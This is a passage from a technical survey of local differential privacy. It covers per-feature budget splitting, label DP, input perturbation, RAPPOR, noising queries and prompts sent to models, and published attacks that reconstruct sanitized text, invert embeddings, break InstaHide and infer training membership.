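Some single numbers are even harder to estimate. *Functional Estimation under Local Differential Privacy* (2026) studies entropy, which measures how evenly people are spread over a set of categories. With S categories, a useful estimate takes on the order of S raw records but S²/ε² locally private ones. For 1,000 diagnosis codes at ε = 0.5, that is about 1,000 raw records or 4 million private ones, ignoring constants. Entropy depends heavily on rare categories, which local noise hides first.

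### Splitting ε over many features

A training record contains many values. *Locally Private Learning without Interaction Requires Separation* (2018) notes that composition applies to them too, so their combined privacy loss has to stay within one ε.

Suppose a diabetes record consists of 21 yes/no answers (20 inputs and the diagnosis), and the patient wants ε = 1 for the whole record. Splitting ε evenly leaves 1/21 for each answer, so each is reported correctly with a probability of 51.2%. On average, 10.75 of the 21 answers are correct, compared with 10.5 if they were chosen by coin flips. With the same share of ε, the Laplace noise added to an age between 0 and 100 would have a standard deviation of about 3,000 years.

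It is better for each patient to answer one randomly chosen question with the whole ε than to answer every question with a share of it. With n patients and d questions, each question then gets n/d answers at ε, an effective sample size of about ε²n/d. Splitting ε gives each question n answers at ε/d, an effective sample size of about ε²n/d². Duchi and colleagues proved that ε²n/d is the best possible effective sample size, up to constants, for several standard problems with d features. With 10,000 patients, 20 features and ε = 0.5, ε²n/d is about 125.

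Their own method also achieves this rate, but uses the whole record. The phone draws a random list of 21 answers. With probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε), it draws from the lists that match the true record in more than half of the positions; otherwise it draws from the rest. At ε = 1, each answer is right 54% of the time instead of 51.2%, which reduces the number of patients needed by a factor of about 12. On data about drug use, the method had roughly a fifth of the mean squared error of Laplace noise at the same ε.

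The published rule has a flaw when the number of answers is even. Some lists then match the record in exactly half the positions, and the rule includes them in both groups. Such a list can be 1 + e^ε times as likely under one record as under another, so a nominal ε of 1 is really 1.31. Putting these lists in only one group, or adding a dummy question, would be a simple fix.

Local DP does worst on high-dimensional data. Without privacy, statisticians can often find the one relevant feature among thousands, because the number of records they need grows only with the logarithm of the number of features, d. When every phone reports once, without seeing earlier reports, local DP needs a number of records that grows at least in proportion to d. A study of 20,000 genes in 10,000 patients would have far too few patients at a small ε, even if only one gene mattered.

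### Patterns that local DP can and cannot learn

Kasiviswanathan and colleagues proved that, with a reasonable number of people, local methods can learn exactly the patterns that are learnable from statistical queries. A statistical query returns the approximate share of people with a chosen property, such as being over 60 and having diabetes. The learner sees only these shares, not individual records.

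One direction of the proof is easy, because randomised response can estimate any such share. The other direction is more surprising, because a phone may run a very complicated randomiser. Kasiviswanathan and colleagues show how to imitate its output with statistical queries. Local DP limits how much the probability of any output can depend on the record, so a learner can draw a candidate output and use a rough average to decide whether to keep it.

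Parity is the standard example of a pattern that is hard to learn from randomised records. Suppose a patient is ill exactly when an odd number of certain genes are switched on, and the hospital doesn't know which genes. With raw records, this is a system of linear equations, which a computer can solve from a few dozen patients if there are 20 genes. Kasiviswanathan and colleagues give a central DP method that needs only about 1/ε times as many patients. But if each gene is on or off at random, every wrong guess at the set of genes predicts the illness correctly exactly half the time. Averages estimated from randomised records therefore can't show whether one wrong guess is closer than another, and there are about a million sets to try. The number of people needed with randomised records grows exponentially with the number of genes.

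*Exponential Separations in Local Differential Privacy* (2019) qualifies this equivalence, which holds when each person reports once. If the server can return to the same people repeatedly, using a little of their ε each time, some problems need exponentially fewer people. The paper conjectures, but does not prove, that parity is not one of these problems.

Medical risks seldom follow a parity pattern, and most common learning methods can work from averages. For the hospital, the smaller effective sample size is likely to matter far more than the patterns that are impossible to learn from randomised records.

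### Training on noisy reports

The simplest way to train a model is to treat the noisy records as if they were accurate, but this biases the result. In a linear regression with one input, noise with nine times the variance of the input shrinks the estimated slope to a tenth of its true value. The hospital knows how much noise the phones added, so it can subtract that variance and recover the slope, though with a larger random error. For logistic regression and most other models, Duchi and colleagues know of no efficient general correction, because the gradient depends on the true inputs in a more complicated way.

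They recommend randomising gradients instead:

1. The server sends the current weights to one patient's phone.
2. The phone computes the gradient of the loss on her record, whose length must have a known limit.
3. It randomises the gradient with local DP and sends it back.
4. The server updates the weights and goes on to the next patient.

They use a one-number version to estimate the median salary. The server sends out its current guess, and each employee's device uses randomised response to report whether the guess is too high or too low. The server multiplies the reply by (e^ε + 1)/(e^ε − 1) to correct the bias, then adjusts its guess. In their experiment, this gave a lower error than taking the median of noisy salaries.

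In DP-SGD, a trusted server adds one noise vector to the sum of the gradients in a batch. With local randomisation, each gradient gets its own noise vector, so at the same noise level per vector, the total noise in a batch of 500 is about 22 times as large. For logistic regression, Duchi and colleagues proved that the resulting effective sample size of roughly ε²n/d is the best possible under local privacy.

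Noisy gradients are also less reusable than noisy records. They describe how to improve one model at one point in its training, so if the hospital later wants a different model, patients have to report again and use up more of their ε. The phones must also respond in sequence. Kasiviswanathan and colleagues showed, using a variant of parity, that some problems become exponentially harder if the phones report only once and simultaneously.

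### Randomising only the labels

Accuracy improves a great deal if only the diagnosis is secret. *Deep Learning with Label Differential Privacy* (2021) defines label DP by changing what counts as neighbouring datasets: they differ in the label of one example, while all the inputs stay the same. The phone can achieve this with randomised response. For K possible labels, it sends the true one with probability

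e^ε/(e^ε + K − 1)

and each of the others with probability 1/(e^ε + K − 1). At ε = 1 the true label survives 73% of the time with two labels and 23% with ten. In the second case each wrong label has a probability of only 8.5%, so the right one is still the most common, and a model can learn it from enough examples.

With two labels, the correction is the same as in the survey. At ε = ln 3, a model that fits the noisy labels well will predict a 70% risk for a patient whose true risk is 90%, because 1/4 + 0.9/2 = 0.7. A true risk of 50% stays at 50%, so a clinic that only wants to know which patients are more likely than not to have diabetes doesn't need the correction.

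In an earlier paper, *Local Privacy, Data Processing Inequalities, and Minimax Rates* (2013), Duchi, Jordan and Wainwright proved that for linear regression with well-behaved inputs, noise on the labels alone reduces the effective sample size to about ε²n, with no extra division by d. At ε = 0.5, the hospital's 10,000 patients would give an effective sample of about 2,500, compared with 125 if the inputs were private too. Ordinary Laplace noise is enough to achieve this.

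Label DP protects only the diagnosis. Whoever runs the server still receives every patient's exact age, weight and blood sugar, and can often guess the diagnosis from those. Label DP makes more sense when the collector already has the inputs. For example, a shop may know which advertisement a customer saw but not whether she later bought the product elsewhere.

An auditor can test such a guarantee without planting records. In *Observational Auditing of Label Privacy* (2025), an attacker sees each training label alongside a plausible substitute and tries to identify the real one. The paper reports that the method gives a tight estimate of ε for randomised response on a million artificial records.

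### Input perturbation and its two values of ε

Two papers describe methods that seem to avoid these drawbacks, adding noise to each record but achieving accuracy close to that of central methods. *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization with Input Perturbation* (Fukuchi, Tran and Sakuma, 2017) starts from objective perturbation, which adds one random linear term to the loss before training. In the paper's method, the patients supply that term together.

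The method needs a loss that is quadratic in the weights. For linear regression, the loss on one record is

½(w·x − y)² = ½(w·x)² − y(w·x) + ½y².

Each patient sends a noisy copy of x and a noisy copy of yx. If the final model needs noise of variance σ² in the linear term, each of the n patients adds Gaussian noise of variance σ²/n to her copy of yx. When the server sums the reports, the total noise has variance σ², as if a trusted party had added it once. The noise on x acts roughly like extra regularisation, which the proof accounts for. The final model satisfies (ε, δ)-DP, and its error is of the same order as objective perturbation's.

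The server, however, sees each report before the noise has added up. For example, if the published number of diabetic patients needs Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 5, each of 10,000 patients can add noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to a 0 or 1 that records their diagnosis. This protects each patient with about ε = 0.7 at δ = 10⁻⁵ against anyone who sees only the total. But the two possible values are 20 standard deviations apart in each report, so ε against the server is above 200. The server receives numbers such as 0.03 and 0.96 and can read off almost every diagnosis.

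Fukuchi and colleagues acknowledge that the server's guarantee weakens as n grows, and they put its ε on the order of √(nε). For the hospital at ε = 1, that is about 100. This estimate is too low, because their proof relies on a formula for Gaussian noise that they state only for ε below 1. Under the exact formula, ε must exceed μ²/2 for any small δ, where μ is the distance between two records divided by the noise. Since μ grows with √n, the server's ε grows in proportion to n.

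In *Input Perturbation*, Kang, Tong and colleagues (2020) add even less noise to each record, with a standard deviation that shrinks roughly as 1/n. They claim (ε, δ)-DP for the final model and "some kind of privacy" for the original data, but give no local ε.

The proof adds the same noise vector z to every record. If each phone drew its own noise, the noise would mostly cancel in the average, leaving the hospital with about 100 times less noise than the proof assumes. With a shared vector, a server that knows one patient's true record can work out z and remove it from all the others. Positive and negative labels can also cancel the shared noise, which the proof does not account for. If exactly half the patients have diabetes and training starts from zero weights, the first gradient contains no noise. The claimed guarantee is therefore doubtful even for the final model.

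| Method | Guarantee against the server | Guarantee against people who see only the model |
|---|---|---|
| Local DP at ε | ε | ε or better |
| Fukuchi and colleagues | ε that grows with the number of patients | (ε, δ) |
| Kang and colleagues | None stated | (ε, δ) claimed, with a doubtful proof |

These results are consistent with the lower bounds, which apply when the server's ε is small. Fukuchi and colleagues include a parameter α that strengthens both privacy guarantees. The model's ε becomes αε and the server's stated ε falls to the order of √(αnε), but the bound on the error rises to the order of 1/(αn). To keep the server's ε constant as more patients join, α has to shrink as 1/n, so the error bound stops improving.

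The experiments fit this explanation. Fukuchi and colleagues trained on up to 2 million US census records to predict income, and with enough data their model's error approached that of one trained without privacy protection. They used δ = 0.01. That value alone would allow a procedure that publishes 1% of the records in full. Kang and colleagues compared their method with central ones at ε between 0.01 and 0.25 and found similar accuracy. Neither comparison shows that a model can be this accurate when the server's own ε is small.

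Input perturbation can still be useful if patients trust the server but want the noise added before anyone builds a model, though it is not a substitute for local DP.

### RAPPOR, Apple and repeated reports

Companies have used local DP mainly to count common things among very large numbers of users, where the square-root penalty matters least. Google introduced RAPPOR in its Chrome browser in 2014 to collect security statistics, including which home pages people had set, since malware often changes them. Google has since retired it. Apple has used local DP since 2017 to learn, among other things, which emoji are popular and which websites drain the battery when opened in its Safari browser. Microsoft also uses it to collect statistics on how people use Windows applications.

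Even with 10 million users, the noise hides rare events. With ε = ln 3 for a yes/no question, the noise in the count has a standard deviation of about 2,700, so it would hide a malicious home page that affected 1,000 people.

A home page is a string of text rather than a yes or no, so RAPPOR first converts it into a Bloom filter, a row of bits that all start at 0. A few hash functions of the string determine which bits are set to 1. The browser then applies randomised response to every bit. With two hash functions, switching to another home page can change up to four bits, so at ln 3 per bit the ε for the home page is about 4.4. Google could estimate how common a particular page was by comparing the corrected bit counts with the bits that page sets. *Building a RAPPOR with the Unknown* (2015) extends the system to strings the collector doesn't know in advance, and to associations between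 several answers.

Repeated reports are the main threat to such systems. Suppose a phone answers the same yes/no question every day with fresh coin flips at ε = ln 3. Each answer is right 75% of the time, but the majority answer is right 93% of the time after a week and 99.9% after 31 days, when the total ε has reached 34. *RAPPOR* points out that ordinary randomised response gives no long-term protection when the same person answers repeatedly. A daily limit on ε has the same weakness as the dialysis patient's per-visit guarantee.

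*Building a RAPPOR with the Unknown* describes the remedy, which adds noise twice. The browser randomises the Bloom filter once, stores the result and reuses it for every report about the same home page. It randomises the stored bits again for each report. The server can recover at most the stored noisy bits, however many reports it averages, so the total ε stays at 4.4. Without the second round, every report about that page would contain the same bits, which could be used to track the user.

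This protection lasts only while the true answer stays the same. A new home page needs a new stored version, with its own ε. A patient's weight or blood sugar changes from day to day, so the phone would need new noise for almost every reading, and the privacy losses would add up again.

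## Adding noise to the inputs users send to a trained model

The host of a trained model receives the inputs that users send to it. For example, when a doctor at another clinic uses the hospital's model to get a prediction, the host receives a patient's age, weight and blood results. The doctor can add noise to these values before sending them, so that neither the host nor anyone who later steals its logs learns the exact values.

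This noise does not protect the 10,000 patients whose records trained the model, because an attacker who wants to learn about them can send queries without noise.

Noise also reduces accuracy more when it is added to a query than when it is added to training records. When thousands of patients randomise their records, the errors partly cancel in the totals, but a prediction depends on a single noisy record, so there are no other records to average out its errors.

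### How much noise a prediction can tolerate

If the noise added to a query is small enough, the model's prediction doesn't change. Zheng and Hu (2026), in *Quantifying Classifier Utility under Local Differential Privacy*, use this to put a lower bound on accuracy, meaning the chance of getting the same prediction as without noise. They work out how far a record can move before the prediction changes, then calculate the probability that the noise stays within that distance, which is the lower bound.

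In their example, a model takes one number between 0 and 1 and answers "yes" if it lies between 0.2 and 0.8. The user's true value is 0.5, so the model tolerates an error of 0.3 in either direction. Two values can differ by at most 1, so the Laplace noise has a scale of 1/ε. The noise stays within the tolerance with probability

1 − e^(−0.3ε).

At ε = 2 this is 0.45, and a probability of 0.8 requires an ε of about 5.4. (The paper prints 0.46 and 5.2.)

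The 45% accuracy with Laplace noise is lower than the 60% a user would get, with perfect privacy, by sending a random number between 0 and 1 regardless of the true value. Laplace noise does worse because it often pushes the value outside this range. The user's software then cuts the value off at 0 or 1, and the model outputs "no" for both.

The piecewise mechanism avoids this problem because its outputs always stay within the range. It usually reports a value close to the true one, and every value further away has a probability density e^ε times lower. In the same example at ε = 2, its accuracy is about 85%. Zheng and Hu found that it generally did best in their tests, so a user who has already chosen ε can still gain a lot of accuracy by choosing a better mechanism.

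With several features, the noise on every feature has to stay within the tolerance, so the probabilities of staying within it multiply, while the ε values add. The table is for Laplace noise and a tolerance of 0.3 for every feature.

| Features | ε per feature | Total ε | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 45% |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 20% |
| 10 | 2 | 20 | 0.035% |
| 10 | 12.7 | 127 | 80% |

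With ten features at ε = 2 each, the guaranteed minimum accuracy is too low to be useful, even though a total ε of 20 gives very little privacy. Real accuracy can be far higher than the guaranteed minimum, because a large error in one feature often leaves the prediction unchanged, and even a model that receives pure noise is sometimes right by chance.

Zheng and Hu also tested real models, including a logistic regression that predicts strokes. They added noise to two of its inputs, age and body mass index (BMI). For a 79-year-old with high blood pressure and a BMI of 24, the prediction stays the same at any BMI and at any age above about 63. With the piecewise mechanism at ε = 2 per feature, their formula gives an accuracy of 77%. When they ran the model on 2,000 noisy versions of the record at each ε, the measured accuracy closely matched the formula. For a random forest, which combines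 many decision trees, measured accuracy was further above the lower bound.

The result depends heavily on the patient. By the same formula, a 65-year-old with otherwise identical data would get the same prediction only about half the time, because 65 is close to the cutoff. The total ε of 4 covers only age and BMI. The host sees the other inputs exactly, including the high blood pressure, and could use them to estimate the patient's age.

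Images are much harder. On handwritten digits reduced to 49 pixels, the guaranteed accuracy began to rise noticeably only above ε = 4 per pixel, or 196 for the whole image. Measured accuracy was higher, but this test and another on bank customers used a weaker form of privacy, in which most of the mechanisms have a 10% chance of sending a user's true record with no protection.

To choose ε this way, users need to know how much error the model tolerates near their own record. But if they probed the model with similar records, the host could guess the original from the probes. Zheng and Hu suggest first sending queries spread over the whole range of possible inputs, which is practical for two or three features but hardly for twenty.

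### Repeated queries

A user who gets an implausible answer may well resend the input with fresh noise. Suppose blood sugar can range over 400 mg/dL. At ε = 2, Laplace noise has a standard deviation of 283 mg/dL, enough to hide whether a patient is healthy or severely diabetic. But a host that receives 100 independently noised copies of the same reading can average them, which reduces the standard deviation to 28 mg/dL, low enough to tell a normal reading of 90 from a dangerous one of 250. The formal privacy guarantee also weakens, since by composition 100 releases at ε = 2 have a total ε of 200.

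Repetition can help the user for the same reason it helps the host. If the doctor sent 11 noisy copies of the 79-year-old's record and took the majority answer, accuracy would rise from 77% to about 98%, but the total ε would rise from 4 to 44. In the one-number example with Laplace noise, each answer is wrong 55% of the time, so the majority answer would be wrong even more often.

The host has to know which queries concern the same person, but an account name or an unusual combination of exact features is often enough to link them. Storing one noisy version of the record and reusing it, as RAPPOR does with its stored bits, stops the leak from growing. But a wrong prediction then stays wrong however often the doctor repeats the query.

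### Replacing words under metric DP

Many queries are now text, such as a clinical note that a doctor pastes into a chatbot. Ordinary local DP would have to make this note hard to distinguish from every other possible text, including a recipe or a love letter, so hardly anything useful would survive. Most methods that replace single words therefore use a weaker definition called metric DP. Meisenbacher, Bodea and colleagues (2025), in *The Double-edged Sword of LLM-based Data Reconstruction*, give it as

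Pr[R(x) = z] ≤ e^(ε·d(x, x′)) · Pr[R(x′) = z],

where d(x, x′) is the distance between two words. The distance usually comes from word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place words with similar meanings close together.

Some methods add noise to a word's embedding and return the nearest word. SanText instead replaces a word x with a word z chosen with probability proportional to exp(−ε·d(x, z)/2). The ½ is necessary, as in the corrected voting method, because changing the original word can change both a replacement's weight and the sum of the weights.

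Under metric DP, the protection weakens as the distance between two inputs grows. Suppose ε = 1 and "diabetes" is at distance 1 from "asthma" and 8 from "pregnancy". A given output can be at most 2.7 times as likely for "diabetes" as for "asthma", but up to 2,981 times as likely for "diabetes" as for "pregnancy". The host may be unsure which chronic disease the patient has and still be nearly certain that she isn't asking about a pregnancy. Local DP at ε = 1 would limit the factor to 2.7 for every pair of words.

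The privacy that a given ε provides also depends on the scale of the distances. If an engineer switches to embeddings in which all distances are twice as long, the same ε permits twice the privacy loss. The guarantee is also per word, so at ε = 1, a 208-word review has a total ε of 208, which is then multiplied by the distances. The noise doesn't change the number of words, so the host learns the exact length of the original.

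Meisenbacher and colleagues tested SanText on restaurant and shop reviews by ten frequent authors. A classifier predicted whether each review was positive, and an attacker tried to identify its author. The table shows the results at about ε = 1 per word.

| Text | Sentiment correct | Author identified by an attacker trained on original reviews | Author identified by an attacker trained on noisy reviews |
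|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.7% | 95.0% | not applicable |
| SanText | 93.2% | 43.2% | 82.9% |
| SanText, then rewritten by GPT-4o mini | 95.3% | 32.8% | 68.6% |

SanText appears quite effective against an attacker who ignores the noise, but an adaptive attacker, who runs SanText on other reviews by the same authors and trains on the results, still identifies 83% of them. On sentiment, SanText scored exactly 93.2% at all three noise levels in this test, with no variation between runs, which suggests that the classifier had learned to answer "positive" every time.

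For the last row, Meisenbacher and colleagues asked language models to reconstruct the original reviews, expecting this to undo the protection. GPT-4o mini recovered more of the meaning but replaced each author's style with its own, which made the authors harder to identify. A user could take this step before sending the text, as it is only post-processing. However, it doesn't always help and can make predictions less accurate. On posts from a mental-health forum, a classifier correctly named the author's condition for 72% of the original posts, 63% to 65% after SanText and 52% to 56% after the rewriting.

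In all these tests, the classifier was trained on text with the same noise. A host's model would probably do worse if it had been trained only on clean text.

Language models can also use the surrounding words to guess what a replaced word was. Pang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Reconstruction of Differentially Private Text Sanitization via Large Language Models*, reported recovery rates from 72% with Llama 2 to 94% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The attack links noisy text to text the model saw in training, so an unpublished clinical note should be harder to recover. *On the Vulnerability of Text Sanitization* (2024) derives the best possible reconstruction attacks, with and without context, and calculates limits on their success, which are more reassuring than the failure of one particular attack.

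Adding the same amount of noise to every word also wastes privacy protection on words such as "the". *Mask-Free Privacy Extraction and Rewriting* (2026) attributes the broken grammar and lost meaning in the output to this. According to *SharedRequest* (2026), newer methods replace only sensitive words or choose each replacement from a short list of similar words. But if "diabetes" can only be replaced with another disease, the host knows for certain that the original word was a disease.

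### Paraphrasing the whole prompt

DP-Prompt, a method from 2023, has a small language model on the user's own computer paraphrase the text before sending it. The privacy comes from the random choice of each token. Suppose the model gives every possible next token a score within a range of width R, and picks one with a probability proportional to exp(score/T), where T is the temperature. A different original text can change each score by at most R, so by the same argument as for SanText, each token satisfies pure local DP at

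ε = 2R/T.

The same formula shows why a small ε produces nonsense. The best token can be at most e^(ε/2) times as likely as the worst one, or 148 times at ε = 10. If the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens and all the others have the lowest score, the model then picks the best token less than 0.5% of the time. Picking it half the time requires an ε of about 21 per token, which adds up to about 2,100 for a paraphrase of 100 tokens.

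The outputs in *Beyond Theoretical Bounds* (Li, Grivet Sébert and colleagues, 2026) are consistent with this arithmetic. At ε = 10 per token, DP-Prompt turned a short product review into a string of unrelated words. At ε = 1,000, it returned the review almost word for word, including the customer's request not to share their name or email address.

Li and colleagues compared six rewriting methods by having an attacker guess which of two possible originals a rewritten text came from. They used the attacker's success rate to estimate a lower bound on the real ε, and their test could measure values up to about 7.5. For two methods that add noise to an embedding of the whole sentence, the estimate stayed close to zero even at a stated ε of 1,000. Methods that state ε per token leaked much more at the same stated ε, because their total ε grows with the length of the text. A user who compares two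 products by their advertised ε could therefore easily pick the less private one.

A low score in this test can also mean that the output is useless. One paraphraser wrote similar sentences at every setting, and they had little connection to the original. DP-BART, one of the sentence methods, seemed safe partly because the step that turns its noisy embeddings back into text tended to produce stock phrases. When Li and colleagues attacked the noisy embeddings directly, they could identify the originals almost perfectly at the highest settings.

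Another option is to rewrite a query to leave out whatever the remote model doesn't need, though this gives no DP guarantee. *Need to Know* (2026) tests this approach with small local models that combine the remote model's answer with the private details. On medical questions, the usefulness score rose from 60.7 with Llama 3.1 8B alone to 66.7 with the combined approach, and from 47.3 to 62.0 with Qwen 2.5 7B. The gain is fairly small for Llama, the stronger local model, and a user who can accept the lower score can use the local model alone and send nothing.

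### Changing letters to hide names

*Protecting User Prompts Via Character-Level Differential Privacy* (Batan Arachchige, Asghar and colleagues, 2026) uses language models' ability to correct typing errors. It applies randomised response to each character, either keeping it or replacing it with one of 93 other symbols. The remote model then repairs the text as well as it can and carries out the task. It can usually restore a damaged common word from its context, but not a rare surname or a telephone number.

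They tested the method on medical records, with GPT-4o mini as the remote model. The sensitive words were mainly names, places and contact details.

| ε per character | Characters that survive | Sensitive words restored | Other words restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 37% | 0.01% | 4.7% |
| 5.5 | 72% | 17.9% | 70.0% |
| 7 | 92% | 74.1% | 92.5% |

The useful range of ε is narrow. At ε = 5.5, summaries of the repaired notes were about 80% similar to summaries of the originals, while the model restored fewer than a fifth of the sensitive words. At ε = 7, it restored three-quarters of them. Asking the model to repair the text again at ε = 5.5 raised the share of sensitive words restored only from 17.9% to 19.3%.

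The formal guarantee is very weak, because even at ε = 5.5 per character, a six-letter name has a total ε of 33 and a 1,000-character note has 5,500. The name is protected because the model can't guess it from context, but the diagnosis is usually a common word that the model is meant to restore. The method therefore suits a doctor who wants to hide the patient's identity rather than the diagnosis. Even then, a rare disease and a few dates may identify the patient.

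Adding new noise each time the same text is sent would quickly undo this protection. At ε = 5.5, a random six-letter string reaches the host unchanged about 14% of the time. If the host received five independently noised copies, it could recover the string about 87% of the time by taking the most frequent symbol in each position. This could easily happen by accident, since chat programs often resend the whole conversation with each new message. The program should therefore store the noisy text and send the same version every time.

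### Noise on embeddings

A user's computer can also convert the text into an embedding and send that instead. Search systems already store documents in this form. Attackers can train a model to turn an embedding back into text, even though it looks like a meaningless list of several hundred numbers. A common defence is to add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each number, which hardly affects search results but badly disrupts the standard attack.

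*Denoising-Aware Inversion* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) shows why the standard attack fails and how to repair it. The attack guesses a text, has the service embed the guess, and corrects it using the difference between its embedding and the target's. When both embeddings are noisy, this difference contains random error even if the guess is perfect. For embeddings of 768 numbers, the error has a length of about 0.39, compared with 0.28 for the noise in a single embedding, so the attack keeps adjusting its guess in response to noise.

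Their repair is to train a network h that removes noise from an embedding y before the attack begins. The attacker never sees a clean embedding, so it can't measure the network's error directly. It can instead minimise

‖h(y) − y‖² + 2σ² · div h(y) − dσ²,

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, d is the number of dimensions and div h(y) measures how strongly the output reacts to small changes in the input. On average, this equals the squared distance between h(y) and the clean embedding. The attacker needs to know σ, but can estimate it to within about 1% by submitting one text of its own ten times.

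The table shows the word overlap between the recovered and original texts for two embedding models, measured by F1 score (1 is perfect). The attack recovered at most 32 tokens of each text.

| Situation | GTR-base | GTE-base |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| Noise, standard attack retrained on noisy embeddings | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| Noise, attack with noise removal | 0.77 | 0.63 |

The noise lowered an adaptive attacker's score against GTR-base by only about a tenth. The attack still scored 0.72 with twice as much noise, and it scored 0.77 on medical exam questions, which it had not been trained on.

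This is less surprising given how little noise is added. If embeddings have length 1, as they do in many systems, two of them can be up to 2 apart, which is 200 standard deviations of the noise. For Gaussian noise and any small δ, ε must then exceed half the square of 200, or 20,000. A guarantee of ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁵ would take about 120 times as much noise, making the noise vector over 30 times as long as the embedding. A search system probably couldn't find relevant results with that much noise.

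*Towards Privacy-Preserving Large Language Model* (2026) finds that Laplace noise resists reconstruction better than Gaussian noise at the same ε. This is probably because Laplace noise is larger in high dimensions, where its scale has to cover the sum of the changes across all dimensions. The result doesn't show that Laplace noise hides more for the same loss of accuracy.

Some systems split a language model so that its first layers run on the user's device, which sends their output (the activations) to the host. *LLM-Attack Suite* (2026) reports that an attack recovered every token of a set of clinical notes written from templates when the system added no noise. On passages of code, encyclopedia text and dialogue, it recovered at least 77% of tokens without noise and still recovered between 10% and 55% with strong Gaussian noise. *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding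 for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a system that runs the sensitive steps in sealed hardware and so needs no noise.

### Noise that a network learns

*Shredder* (2019) trains the noise, whereas the methods so far choose it without considering which information the model uses. The user's device runs the first layers of a network and adds noise to the activations before sending them. Training keeps the network's weights fixed and makes the noise as large as possible while the predictions stay accurate. If the developer knows which fact to hide, such as a person's identity in a photograph, training can also penalise noise that lets another model predict it.

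Cloak, the method in *Not All Features Are Equal* (2020), suppresses the parts of the input that matter least to the prediction before the device sends anything. If the hospital's model does not use a patient's postcode, the host does not need to receive it. Suppressing such features is a good idea even without any noise. But the features that remain are the ones the model relies on, which for a diabetes model include blood sugar.

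Shredder is evaluated by its loss of accuracy and by mutual information, the average number of bits the host learns about the input. Training uses the signal-to-noise ratio as a simpler substitute for mutual information. This ratio can be misleading because adding the same large pattern to every query would improve it but hide nothing from a host that knows the pattern and subtracts it.

Even an exact value for the mutual information would not limit how much leaks about one user. Suppose one patient in 1,000 has HIV. A patient's HIV status then carries only 0.011 bits of information on average, because it is almost always negative. If a patient's full record contains 20 bits and the noise removes 99% of them, the remaining 0.2 bits are enough to reveal every patient's HIV status with certainty.

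As with PAC privacy, the average can hide rare but severe leaks. A system that conceals 99 records completely and sends the hundredth unchanged still removes 99% of the information.

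## Perturbing training data and outputs without a proof

Shredder and Cloak are examples of heuristic perturbation, noise or distortion added for privacy with no proven bound on what leaks. Engineers also apply it to training records and to a model's answers. It usually reduces accuracy much less than DP does, and some versions work on a model that is already in use. But the only evidence that such a method protects privacy is that attacks on it have failed, so testing it with a weak attack can make a poor method look safe.

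### Noise and altered copies in the training data

The simplest heuristic is to add random noise to every training record and then train as usual. Suppose the hospital wants to share its records with a university and adds noise to each patient's 20 blood measurements. The file may look safe because none of its numbers are exact.

Blood measurements are correlated, however, while the noise on each one is independent. If nearly all the real variation between patients lies along two combinations of the measurements, an attacker can find those two in the noisy file and discard the other 18. This removes 90% of the noise variance and very little of the signal, so the typical error falls to about a third of its original size. The local DP guarantee still holds after this filtering, because filtering is post-processing and ε already covers all 20 measurements together. An engineer who chooses the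 noise level by looking at one column at a time has no such guarantee.

A model can also be trained on slightly altered copies of each record, which reduces overfitting. An overfitted model fits its training records much better than new ones, and this makes it easier to attack. Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks*, tested this training method on 2,500 photographs from CIFAR-10, with copies shifted by up to five pixels. Accuracy on new photographs rose from 49.7% to 58.7%, and the usual membership inference attack became weaker. But an attack that also queried the shifted copies became stronger, because the model had learned those too. This attack did better than the usual attack did on the model trained without copies.

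### Mixing and masking images with InstaHide

InstaHide encodes images so heavily that people cannot recognise them, yet a network can still learn from them. It won second place in the 2020 Bell Labs Prize. The strongest version works as follows:

1. Pick two private images and four public ones.
2. Average the six images pixel by pixel, using random weights that add up to 1.
3. Flip the sign of each pixel value at random.
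4. Mix the labels of the two private images with the same weights.

The data owner then publishes the encoded images, and anyone can train on them in the ordinary way.

Carlini, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *Is Private Learning Possible with Instance Encoding?*, broke the method in the year it appeared. The sign flips were easy to handle, since −0.3 and 0.3 have the same absolute value. InstaHide's larger weakness was that it encodes each image again for every pass through the data. Its inventors had published a challenge with 5,000 encodings of 100 private images, in which each private image was part of about 100 encodings.

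Carlini and colleagues trained a neural network to tell whether two encodings shared a private image, and it was right 91% of the time. They used it to group the encodings by their source. Averaging the absolute values within a group blurs the other images enough to make the shared image recognisable. The mixed labels also reveal most of the weights. For example, a label that is 0.3 "cat" and 0.2 "ship" shows how much of each image went in. With the weights, Carlini and colleagues solved for the pixels and recovered nearly identical copies of all 100 images.

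Mixing more images into each encoding made the attack stronger. An attacker who knew the public images could usually reconstruct a private image from a single encoding.

They also proved limits that apply to other encodings. Suppose a model can predict a patient's diagnosis from her encoded record with 60% accuracy, and other models can do the same for many unrelated traits. If two patients differ in 50 of those traits, an attacker who has an encoding from one of them can predict all 50 and choose the patient who matches more of the predictions. If the errors are independent, the attacker chooses correctly about 92% of the time. Local DP with a small ε avoids this problem by making each noisy record nearly useless for predicting anything about that patient.

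### Hiding confidence scores

Models tend to be more confident about records from their training data. If the hospital's model gives one patient a 99.9% probability of diabetes and similar patients about 90%, an attacker may suspect that her record was in the training data. The hospital could round its scores or return only "diabetes" or "no diabetes".

The label alone still leaks. In the simplest attack, the attacker guesses that a record was in the training data if the model gets its label right. From even odds, the success rate is

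1/2 + (training accuracy − test accuracy)/2.

If the model is right for 99% of its training patients and 80% of new ones, this gap attack succeeds 59.5% of the time with one query per record.

With more queries, the attacker can work out the hidden score. In logistic regression, let p be the predicted probability of diabetes. The distance from a record to the point where the label changes is

|ln(p/(1 − p))| / ‖w‖,

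where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector. This distance increases with the model's confidence, so measuring it reveals the same information. An attacker can raise or lower a patient's blood sugar in repeated queries until the answer flips. If readings span 400 mg/dL, halving the range ten times locates the flip to within 0.4 mg/dL.

Neural networks have no such exact formula, but Choquette-Choo and colleagues found that the distance is a good substitute for confidence. On CIFAR-10, their attack matched the best attack that used scores with about 2,500 queries per record, at a cost of roughly $0.25. A simpler attack adds random noise to the record and counts how often the predicted label stays the same. It was the best of their label-only attacks when they allowed fewer than 300 queries.

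### MemGuard

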